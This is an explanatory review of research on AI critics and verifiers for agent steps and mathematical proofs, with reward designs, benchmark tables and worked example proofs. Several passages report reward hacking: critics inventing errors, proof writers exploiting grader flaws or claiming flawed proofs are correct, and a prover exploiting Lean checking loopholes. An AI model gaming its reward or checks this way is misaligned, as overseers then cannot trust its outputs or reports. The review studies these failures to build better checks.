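Developers can avoid false alarms during a run by using the critic only in training. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, had Gemma 4 31B review every step that a student agent took on practice tasks and write a critique and a corrected action for each wrong step. They then showed the student its own mistake, followed by a message that the step was wrong, and trained it to produce the critique and the correction. After training, the student works without the reviewer.

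The comparison method trained the student on the same corrected actions without the mistakes or critiques. The table shows success rates on new tasks in customer service and online shopping.

| Tasks | Student | Before training | Corrected actions only | Critiques only | Critiques and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Customer service | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
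| Customer service | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Customer service | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Shopping | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Shopping | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Shopping | Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Shopping | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Adding critiques helped in all eight cases, by an average of 8.4 points. Without the last row, the average is 5.6. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrected actions alone every time, even though the student never practised the right action for the steps it had got wrong. An explanation such as "the policy requires confirmation first" seems to apply to more situations than a single corrected action does.

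The reviewer could read the reference solution, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this privileged information in customer service, success after training was an average of 7.5 points lower across the three smaller students. Gemma 4 E2B went from 46.6% to 34.2%, Gemma 4 E4B from 52.1% to 44.7%, and Nemotron from 60.3% to 57.7%. All three still did better than before training, but the two Gemma students did worse than they had with only the corrected actions of a fully informed reviewer.

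The team did not test corrected actions from a reviewer without the privileged information, so it's unclear how much critiques add when the reviewer has to work out the right answer itself. The method is practical for practice tasks because developers usually have reference solutions for them. For real customer requests, they would first need someone to establish what the agent should have done.

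## Training models to find errors in written proofs

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a model is asked to find every prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime. It tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, finds that only 3 works, and answers 3. The answer is correct, but five trials don't rule out the primes it didn't try. A proof has to rule out every prime except 3. If p is a prime other than 3, then p² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so p² + 2 is a multiple of 3 greater than 3 and can't be prime.

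Many problems ask only for a proof, so they have no final answer to compare. For example, one problem at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asked contestants to prove that the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed a given number once the odd number n is large enough.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), human judges checked the reasoning behind models' correct answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, so that only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the models said they could not solve the problem only 114 times, and 109 of those were from o3.

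Earlier work on checking mathematical reasoning focused on single steps. PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023, contains human judgments of the steps in model-written solutions, for use in training models to check steps. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to judge complete proofs without a reference solution. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematical experts then gave a sample of the proofs one of three scores:

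- **1:** the proof is complete and justifies every step.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details.
- **0:** the proof contains a fatal error or a critical gap.

The critic reads a problem and a proof, describes any issues it finds, and ends with its own score. If the expert's score is s and the critic's is s′, the critic earns a score reward of

1 − |s′ − s|.

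For a proof that the expert scored 0, the critic receives a reward of 1 if it also gives 0, 0.5 if it gives 0.5, and 0 if it gives 1. The training program multiplies this reward by a format reward, which is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward ignores the content of the critique, so a critic can get full reward on a flawed proof while inventing errors. The argument from five trials deserves a 0, and a critic that gives it 0 because "123 is prime" (it is 3 × 41) gets the same reward as one that points out the missing general argument. On a sound proof, an invented error usually lowers the critic's reward because it leads the critic to score the proof below 1. The loophole therefore affects flawed proofs, where a reader most needs a true explanation.

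The team closed it with meta-verification, a second check on whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. Experts rated the first critic's critiques on the same three-point scale, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They then trained the critic again with the reward

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. The false objection about 123 should now earn 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Multiplication is important here, because adding the rewards would still pay the critic for a correct score with a made-up reason.

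On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the team had just trained the critic to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise may therefore come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates more highly but that are no more correct. Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings from before and after this training to check whether the critiques improved. The unchanged accuracy also suggests that the training improved the critic's explanations but not its verdicts.

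### Replacing the human labels

As the team's proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. The program takes the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
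4. If no critique contains a valid problem, the label is 1. The team discards any remaining proof or sends it to an expert.

Running the critic repeatedly helps catch errors that it finds only sometimes. If one critique has a 20% chance of catching an error and the critiques are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 catches it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. More critiques also produce more false alarms, which the second step is meant to remove. This works because confirming an alleged error is easier than finding one. OSVerify, another proof checker, also uses this difference.

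In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure. Repetition does not help when the critic misses an error every time. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and the next version of the critic is trained to rate it as sound.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models label proofs and people check a small sample of the labels. Three models judged each proof five times in all, and the team kept the proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked some proofs from each combination of problem source, prompt and proof-writing model, and the team rejected 12 of the 30 combinations examined. In the accepted combinations, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels. This process produced 20,904 training examples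 with less than a tenth of the work of labelling them all by hand.

Yang and colleagues rewarded their critic only for a correct final verdict on whether a proof was sound or flawed, which random guessing gets right half the time. Critiques full of repetition or abrupt, unexplained conclusions therefore sometimes earned the reward, and the critic then produced more of them. In the runs they inspected, severe breakdown often followed within 5 to 10 training steps.

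Response length caused another problem. A common training method gives each response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more. Early in training, the critic's shortest responses were superficial approvals, so rewarding the correct ones taught it to approve proofs quickly. Weighting every word equally led to long, repetitive critiques, so the team settled on a mixture of the two weighting methods.

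A second model withheld the reward from malformed critiques. It checked only the writing, so unlike meta-verification, it would not stop a critic from inventing an error in fluent prose. With these changes, the largest version's verdicts were right on 82.4% of 238 proofs that two people had labelled, up from 72.5% before training.

### How often models agree with expert graders

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then

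0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

Dekoninck and colleagues then asked models to grade 292 of the proofs, with and without a reference solution. The table shows how often each model's single-attempt verdict matched the human label. OPC-R1-8B is a version of R1-Qwen3-8B that the team trained on other proofs from the corpus.

| Model | Without solution | With solution |
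|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 75.4% |

GPT-5 agreed with a human judge about as often as a second human judge did. Providing the reference solution made no significant difference for any model, perhaps because the stronger ones already understood the problem well enough to judge a proof without it.

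Accuracy alone can overstate a judge's ability. Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) showed that a classifier can score well on this test using superficial clues. A very simple classifier trained on a numerical summary of each problem and proof reached 75.3%, above Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6%. It probably exploited facts such as that models often fail at geometry, and that the OpenAI models, which wrote more correct proofs, often separated sections with a row of dashes. A cruder rule based on the word "triangle" and those dashes scored 65.1%, barely better than rejecting every proof.

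Mahdavi and colleagues also tested judges on 429 other proofs that experts had marked out of 7, counting 6 or 7 as sound. They report precision and recall, plus accuracy for two of the judging methods. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were sound. The missed-error rates below are estimates based on that share. Each verdict is the majority of five attempts. Some judges had a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points.

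| Judge | Marking scheme | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, standard prompt | No | 8% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, standard prompt | Yes | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strict prompt | No | 0.4% | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard prompt | No | 40% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard prompt | Yes | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B, strict prompt | No | 5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | No | 7% | 34% |
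| Qwen3-30B after training | Yes | 6% | 24% |

For GPT-OSS, the wording of the prompt changed the results more than the marking scheme did. With the strict prompt, which demands a rigorous justification for every step, it passed almost no flawed proofs but rejected three quarters of the sound ones. The marking scheme helped the weaker Qwen model much more. Judging each step separately and passing only proofs with no flagged step had a similar effect to the strict prompt. GPT-OSS's missed errors fell from about 8% to 1%, but its false alarms rose from 21% to 64%, as one would expect when a single mistaken flag is enough to reject a long proof.

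Reinforcement learning on human verdicts made Qwen much stricter. To test whether it had also become better at mathematics, Mahdavi and colleagues had it grade solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions reached the right answer. Before training, 60% of the solutions Qwen passed had the right answer. After training, 63% did, a difference within the noise. The share of right-answer solutions that Qwen passed fell from 67% to 17%. The researchers suspect that the training mostly taught Qwen to notice improper style, such as missing justifications.

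Even a strong judge can be useless when correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 attempts by GPT-OSS at two hard problems, 5 and 6, from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 passed seven, a miss rate of only 15%, yet every proof it approved was wrong. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

### Proofs with planted errors

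In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made grading harder by planting subtle errors in correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. They chose each error, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, to lower the score by a certain number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7, and 20 models then did the same.

For graded scores, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

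κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that pair would occur by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best result without them was 0.53. These results are much worse than GPT-5's near-human score on the Open Proof Corpus, but this test is harder because it requires partial credit rather than a yes-or-no verdict and its errors were planted to escape notice. It has only six underlying problems, and the newest models tested date from April 2026.

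Graders gave higher marks when they had the reference solution and marking scheme. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave on average 1.2 to 1.3 points too many, depending on the version. Without them, it gave 0.4 to 0.6 too few. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off went from 2.1 points too many to 2.5 too few. With reasoning on, it was too harsh in both conditions, by 0.6 points with the reference material and 1.4 without. One possible reason for the generous grades is that the planted errors were in edited copies of the reference solution, so a grader comparing the two texts would find that they mostly matched.

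To improve the grades, Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7 and rate how fair each defence was. A program then directed further ratings to the marks that looked most promising or that it had examined least. With Gemini 3 Pro, this raised kappa to 0.63, from 0.46 for the best majority vote, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash kappa stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it doesn't work for unsolved problems.

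### Training a proof writer against an imperfect critic

A critic that scores proofs can also supply the reward for a model that writes them. Shao and colleagues found that their proof writer tended to judge its own proofs correct even when the critic could easily find flaws in them. Dekoninck and colleagues saw a similar weakness in other models. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of proofs by three other models.

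DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer therefore has to follow each proof with a self-assessment. If both parts have the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta.

Here, s is the critic's score for the proof, R_score measures how close the writer's own score is to s, and R_meta rates the writer's self-assessment. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the writer describes the flaw accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. Admitting the flaw therefore earns more than claiming the proof is correct, unless the critic misses the flaw, in which case the false claim can earn the full reward.

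For each contest problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and it had found real flaws in most of the others. This is good evidence that the critic can guide a search, but grades for a few selected proofs don't show how often it misjudges ordinary ones.

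When a critic decides which proofs are rewarded in training, many of the rewarded proofs can be wrong even if it rejects most flawed ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 proofs a model writes are sound, and the critic has GPT-OSS's error rates with the standard prompt and no marking scheme. It would pass about 8 of the sound proofs and 7 of the 90 flawed ones, so almost half of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. If those seven share a feature, such as a confident sentence where a difficult case should be, training makes that feature more frequent. Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead human judges in much the same way.

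Developers know that a proof writer can learn to exploit flaws in the model that grades it. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a proof writer trained with DeepSeekMath-V2 as its critic, and calls this reward "more vulnerable to judge artifacts" than checking final answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) presents a way to predict which flaws in a judge a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training. Models can also exploit the checking of proofs written in a computer-checkable language such as Lean. The model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) found loopholes in the checking procedure, and its pass rate surged until its developers repaired the reward.

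Training with an imperfect critic can still improve a model's proofs. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, using GPT-OSS-20B to grade its proofs against marking schemes that Gemini 3 Pro had written. The model's scores rose in training and on two separate benchmarks. A model that had only learned its grader's quirks would be less likely to improve on the benchmarks, though it still might if their graders had the same quirks.

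Official human grades provide a stronger test. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models with a reward like DeepSeekMath-V2's, but without the part for self-assessment. Their system used this model and two related ones to write, criticise and revise proofs for the 2026 IMO. The system's verifiers estimated its score at about 32 out of 42, and the official graders awarded 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

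The two extra points came from Problems 3 and 6, where the graders gave one point each. The verifiers' estimate was accurate on the other problems, which is encouraging because the system relied on the verifiers throughout. But Moshkov and colleagues also used a separate jury of models after the contest, and it too estimated about 32 points. It overrated the solutions to the same two problems, so a second opinion from another model would not have exposed the mistake. The team concludes that the models have a "shared blind spot".

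## Separating the search for errors in a proof from the test of each one

Asking more models to judge a whole proof doesn't help if they miss the same errors, as Moshkov and colleagues' models did. Another approach is to ask a model about one alleged error at a time, because confirming an error is easier than finding it.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a verifier that uses one model call to search a proof for possible errors and separate calls to test each one. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a similar test, meta-verification, to train its critic, whereas OSVerify applies the test to every new proof and bases its verdict on the result.

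Nie and colleagues had mathematical research in mind, where an AI system may write many proofs, few of them correct, and experts must read every proof the verifier passes. A false alarm could discard a rare correct proof. The team therefore first limits the false-alarm rate, to 5% for example, and then tries to reject as many flawed proofs as possible within that limit.

### How OSVerify checks a proof

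A model first cuts the proof into two consecutive parts at a suitable point, then cuts each part again unless it is too small to divide. In the standard setting, the model stops after two rounds, which gives at most seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, its two parts and their four subparts.

The proposer then looks for errors in each piece. It is also given the problem and the complete proof, since a piece read alone may seem to use an undefined symbol. For each alleged error, it must quote the passage, explain why the claim fails, and show how the failure affects the conclusion. Its instructions encourage it to flag doubtful steps that the proof depends on, because another check will follow. On one set of 200 proofs, it alleged an average of 3.4 errors per proof.

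The validator receives the problem, the complete proof and a single alleged error. It chooses one of three labels:

- **Not real:** the objection misreads the proof, ignores a condition or is itself wrong.
- **Minor:** the error is real but gives no good reason to reject the proof.
- **Substantial:** the error is a good reason to reject the proof.

The validator judges each alleged error 16 times. If p(e) is the share of those verdicts that call error e substantial, the proof's score is

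s = the largest p(e) among all its alleged errors,

or 0 if the proposer found none. OSVerify rejects the proof if s reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more flawed proofs but also raises more false alarms.

Taking the largest value makes sense because a single fatal error invalidates a proof. However, each additional allegation adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each additional step does in a long answer. To keep the risk of rejecting a sound proof at 5% when there are three independent allegations against it, a model can wrongly confirm at most 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 1.7%, of such allegations. The method therefore works only if a model is much better at judging single allegations than whole proofs.

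Nie and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On proofs of research problems, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged alleged errors.

The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first covers 94 proofs with human labels, while the second covers alleged errors that another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled as substantial or not. The second figure also excludes flawed proofs in which the proposer found no errors. The comparison supports the idea that testing an error is easier than finding one, but it doesn't show how well the full procedure works.

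### A short flawed proof

The following invented proof tries to show that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3.

1. The prime p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are both even, and their product, p² − 1, is divisible by 4.
2. For example, 7² − 1 = 44, which is divisible by 4.
3. One of the consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3. It can't be p, so p² − 1 is divisible by 3 and, since it is even, by 6.
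4. Since p² − 1 is divisible by both 4 and 6, it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

The theorem is true, but the proof is invalid. OSVerify might first cut it after step 2 and then separate all four steps. Suppose the proposer makes three allegations:

- **Step 1 fails for p = 2, which is even.** The validator should label this not real, because the theorem covers only primes greater than 3.
- **In step 2, 7² − 1 is 48.** This is true but minor, because no later step uses the example.
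- **Step 4 uses a false rule, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24.** This is substantial.

If the three errors are judged substantial in 0, 1 and 15 of their 16 verdicts, respectively, the score is 15/16, or about 0.94. OSVerify then rejects the proof at any threshold up to that value.

In the third allegation, the number 12 refutes the rule that step 4 uses but not the step's conclusion, because no prime p gives p² − 1 = 12. The validator's instructions require a counterexample to meet every condition of the claim it attacks, so a validator that tested 12 against the conclusion might wrongly dismiss the allegation.

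The proof is also easy to repair. One of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8, and divisibility by 3 then gives divisibility by 24. Whether such an error is fatal depends on the standard in use. Nie and colleagues tell the validator to demand a rigorous solution for olympiad proofs, but to treat a local mistake in a research proof as minor if correcting it would leave the core of the argument unchanged.

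### How many flawed proofs OSVerify rejects

The team used three benchmarks. Putnam100 has 50 official solutions to Putnam problems and 58 flawed ones written by models. H2V, short for Hard2Verify, has 163 flawed and 37 sound model-written solutions to competition problems. FirstProof-Eval has 59 flawed and 35 sound solutions to research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own work. None of the verifiers saw a reference solution.

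The comparison method is voting, in which the same model judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each method rejected with false alarms limited to 5%. Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models to imitate the case where a problem is too hard for the verifier to solve.

| Benchmark | Model | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
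|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Putnam100 | gpt-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| H2V | gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| FirstProof-Eval | gpt-5-mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

OSVerify did better than voting in every row, although it still passed about 40% of the flawed research proofs. More computation alone doesn't explain its advantage. On Putnam100, raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not improve voting. When each method could use about 128,000 tokens per proof on that benchmark, voting rejected 41.4% of the flawed proofs and OSVerify rejected 86.2%.

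Repeating the test can't remove a false alarm that the validator raises every time. For at least one sound proof, the untrained gpt-oss-120b validator judged an objection substantial in all 16 verdicts, so it could not reject any flawed Putnam100 proof without also rejecting a sound one. After training, it rejected 85.8% of the flawed proofs without rejecting any sound ones.

Nie and colleagues trained the validator by rewarding it for correctly deciding whether each alleged error was substantial. They counted every alleged error in a sound proof as not substantial. In a flawed proof, they counted an alleged error as substantial if a validator that could read the reference solution judged it so in at least three of five verdicts. Training did not help on H2V. According to the team, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors that the proposer found there, so any further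 gain would have to come from a better search.

The large gain on Putnam100 may partly reflect writing style. Its correct solutions are all official, while models wrote the flawed ones, and much of the training data came from a similar Putnam collection. A validator could learn to accept proofs written in the official style, much as Mahdavi and colleagues' simple classifier used rows of dashes as a cue. The gain of about four points on FirstProof-Eval, which was not in the training data, is better evidence that the validator became better at judging proofs.

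The team also chose the thresholds on the same proofs it used for the results. In a separate test on Putnam problems, it set them on 100 other sound proofs, using the calculation that E-valuator applies to agents. With a target of at most 5% false alarms, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 flawed proofs and 2 of the 50 sound ones. Voting rejected no proofs, because no usable threshold met the limit. With a 10% limit, OSVerify rejected 47 flawed proofs and voting rejected 17.

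These benchmarks contain so few sound proofs that a handful of wrong labels can change the results. On H2V, a 5% limit on false alarms allows only one among 37 proofs. Nie and colleagues re-examined the benchmark and found that five more proofs labelled sound were flawed, and a human expert confirmed the changes. One relied on the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller ones and no three share a corner, every dividing line runs all the way across. A square divided into a top half and two bottom quarters is a counterexample, because the vertical line stops in the middle. Under the original labels, rejecting this proof would have counted as a false alarm.

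### Self-contained blocks with stated premises

OSVerify shows the validator the complete proof for every allegation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites the proof so that a model can check each part with very little context. A model translates the proof into blocks, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary mathematical language. A block can also inherit premises from a larger section that contains it. The rewritten proof records which blocks use the conclusions of others, and these links may not form a loop because the argument would then be circular.

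The verifier then checks, one block at a time, whether the argument establishes the conclusion from the premises. It treats any other blocks the argument cites as correct. Another model, the calibrator, applies a written standard of strictness to all the objections to determine which ones matter. The system can repeat the whole process and reject a proof if any run finds an error.

One olympiad solution proved early on that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The two statements are far apart in the original solution, but the block for the lemma puts them next to each other, and the verifier caught the error.

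The translation can introduce its own errors. In the invented divisibility proof, a model that knows the theorem might rewrite step 4 as "divisible by 8 and by 3". Every block would then be correct, and the verifier would pass a proof that differs from the original. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair any differences. Leaving out this check worsened the results on Hard2Verify.

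With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, the block method and a direct reading of the proof each found around 90% of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify, but the block method flagged 28% fewer sound steps. The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. The block method found more of these errors than the direct reading, but both missed roughly 40%. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though the block method raised fewer. Some of these objections may have been real errors that nobody had reported.

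A smaller test used 16 research proofs in which human referees had identified 24 errors. A reported error counted as a match only if both its location and its explanation were right. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the block method found 66% of the errors and direct reading found 54%, with almost the same precision (77% and 76%). Because the test had so few errors, the 12-point gap amounts to only about three of them.

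Nie and colleagues combined the two approaches on H2V by having OSVerify's validator test the objections from the block method. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the combination rejected 94.4% of flawed proofs, compared with 89.6% for the block method with voting and 84.7% for OSVerify with its own search. Splitting the proof carefully can therefore matter as much as testing each objection separately. But when the team allowed no false alarms, the block method with voting rejected no flawed proofs, while the combination rejected 92.6%.

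*FaithSieve* (2026) describes a variation that breaks a proof into a tree of small obligations and uses the proof language Lean to help find the first error.

### Requiring an argument for every step

OSVerify passes a proof unless it can confirm a substantial error, whereas the system in Sun (2026), *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, rejects a proof unless it can justify every step. An AI agent divides the proof into small steps and marks them all "open". For each step, it writes a more detailed argument for the same conclusion, listing the earlier statements in the proof and outside theorems the argument uses, and the routine facts it takes as known. The agent may mark the step "verified" only if the argument is complete and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source.

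To mark a step "flawed", the agent must produce specific evidence, such as a false statement or a misused theorem. It then checks the alleged flaw again and reopens the step if the objection was only a quibble. The system rejects the proof if the second check confirms the flaw, or if the agent makes no progress on the open steps in five consecutive attempts. The system can therefore reject a sound proof because the agent doesn't know enough to complete a step.

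Sun tested the system on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 sound and 10 flawed. It caught all ten flawed proofs in each of three trials but rejected three of the sound ones. When the same base model read the proofs one sentence at a time without the strict rules, it caught nine flawed proofs and rejected two sound ones. Both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The strict rules may be preferable when accepting a flawed proof would do more damage than the delay from rejecting a sound one, but a difference of one proof in each direction could easily be chance.

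The three false alarms came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group, an object that describes continuous symmetries. Experts in that area assume such subgroups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition does not guarantee this, so the agent did not assume it. The agent accepted the proof when Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

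The other two proofs answered the same question and divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, which would make the division undefined. Experts assumed that the matrices in this kind of problem have positive diagonals. A specialist would find either complaint tiresome, but a reader from another field might want the missing assumption written down.

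First Proof's problems and solutions are public, which makes tests based on them hard to trust. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the agent had seen this material. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that the model was trained on discussions of the answers.

### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. In each, it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. Nie and colleagues don't name the experts. They also don't report how many other allegations the experts rejected, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

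Finding a mistake in each of the 11 papers may also be easier than it sounds. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a GPT-5 checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers and reported an average of 5.9 per paper at one leading conference in 2025. If a mathematics preprint has several mistakes, a checker can miss most of them and still find one. People reviewed 316 of the alleged mistakes in that study and confirmed 263 (83%), though most were minor. Earlier in 2025, the best model in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* found 21.1% of known serious errors in published papers, and 6.1% of its allegations matched one. The two studies counted different kinds of error, so better models can explain only part of the difference.

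Other cases involve drafts that had already passed several AI reviews. *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves a conjecture about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 12 rounds of review by Claude and GPT models found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one that affected three places and suggested fixes. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than some of the reviewers, so its success was probably due partly to its procedure. Liu is an author of both the proof and OSVerify, though Ping Nie, who worked on the proof, is not the Fan Nie who led the work on OSVerify. Neither account mentions anyone outside the two teams confirming the error.

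Liu also describes a manuscript by Q. Tang about a conjecture of the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, then OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof. Liu doesn't say who confirmed either error, or whether the second was already in the first draft. If it was, OSVerify missed it the first time.

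Nie and colleagues also paired OSVerify with a system that writes proofs, and OSVerify approved proofs of three open statements in the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures linking number theory with other fields. Human experts, again unnamed, later confirmed all three. Liu wrote up one of the proofs and helped write up the other two.

All of these cases come from OSVerify's developers, who chose which ones to report. The cases show that the tool can find errors that several other AI reviews missed, but not how often it does. An outside team could measure that by running OSVerify and ordinary reviews on the same new manuscripts and having independent specialists judge every alleged error.

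Those specialists would need the original documents. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined assessments of ten other results from OpenAI. One assessment alleged that a formula had the wrong polarity. The formula was correct in the typeset source, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol. A validator that received the same extracted text would probably have confirmed the false alarm.

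## Checking proofs by computer and matching them to the written argument

The verifiers in the last two sections read proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and any of them can pass a false step. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, works differently. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms. (The file must not add axioms of its own or contain the word "sorry", which Lean users put in place of a proof they have yet to write.)

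Lean requires details that human readers fill in without noticing, so translating a proof into it could take people months or years. AI systems now do much of this translation, a process called autoformalization. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how Gauss, a system from the start-up Math, Inc., turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, about 42% of the main results had Lean versions.

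### Claim, artefact and verdict

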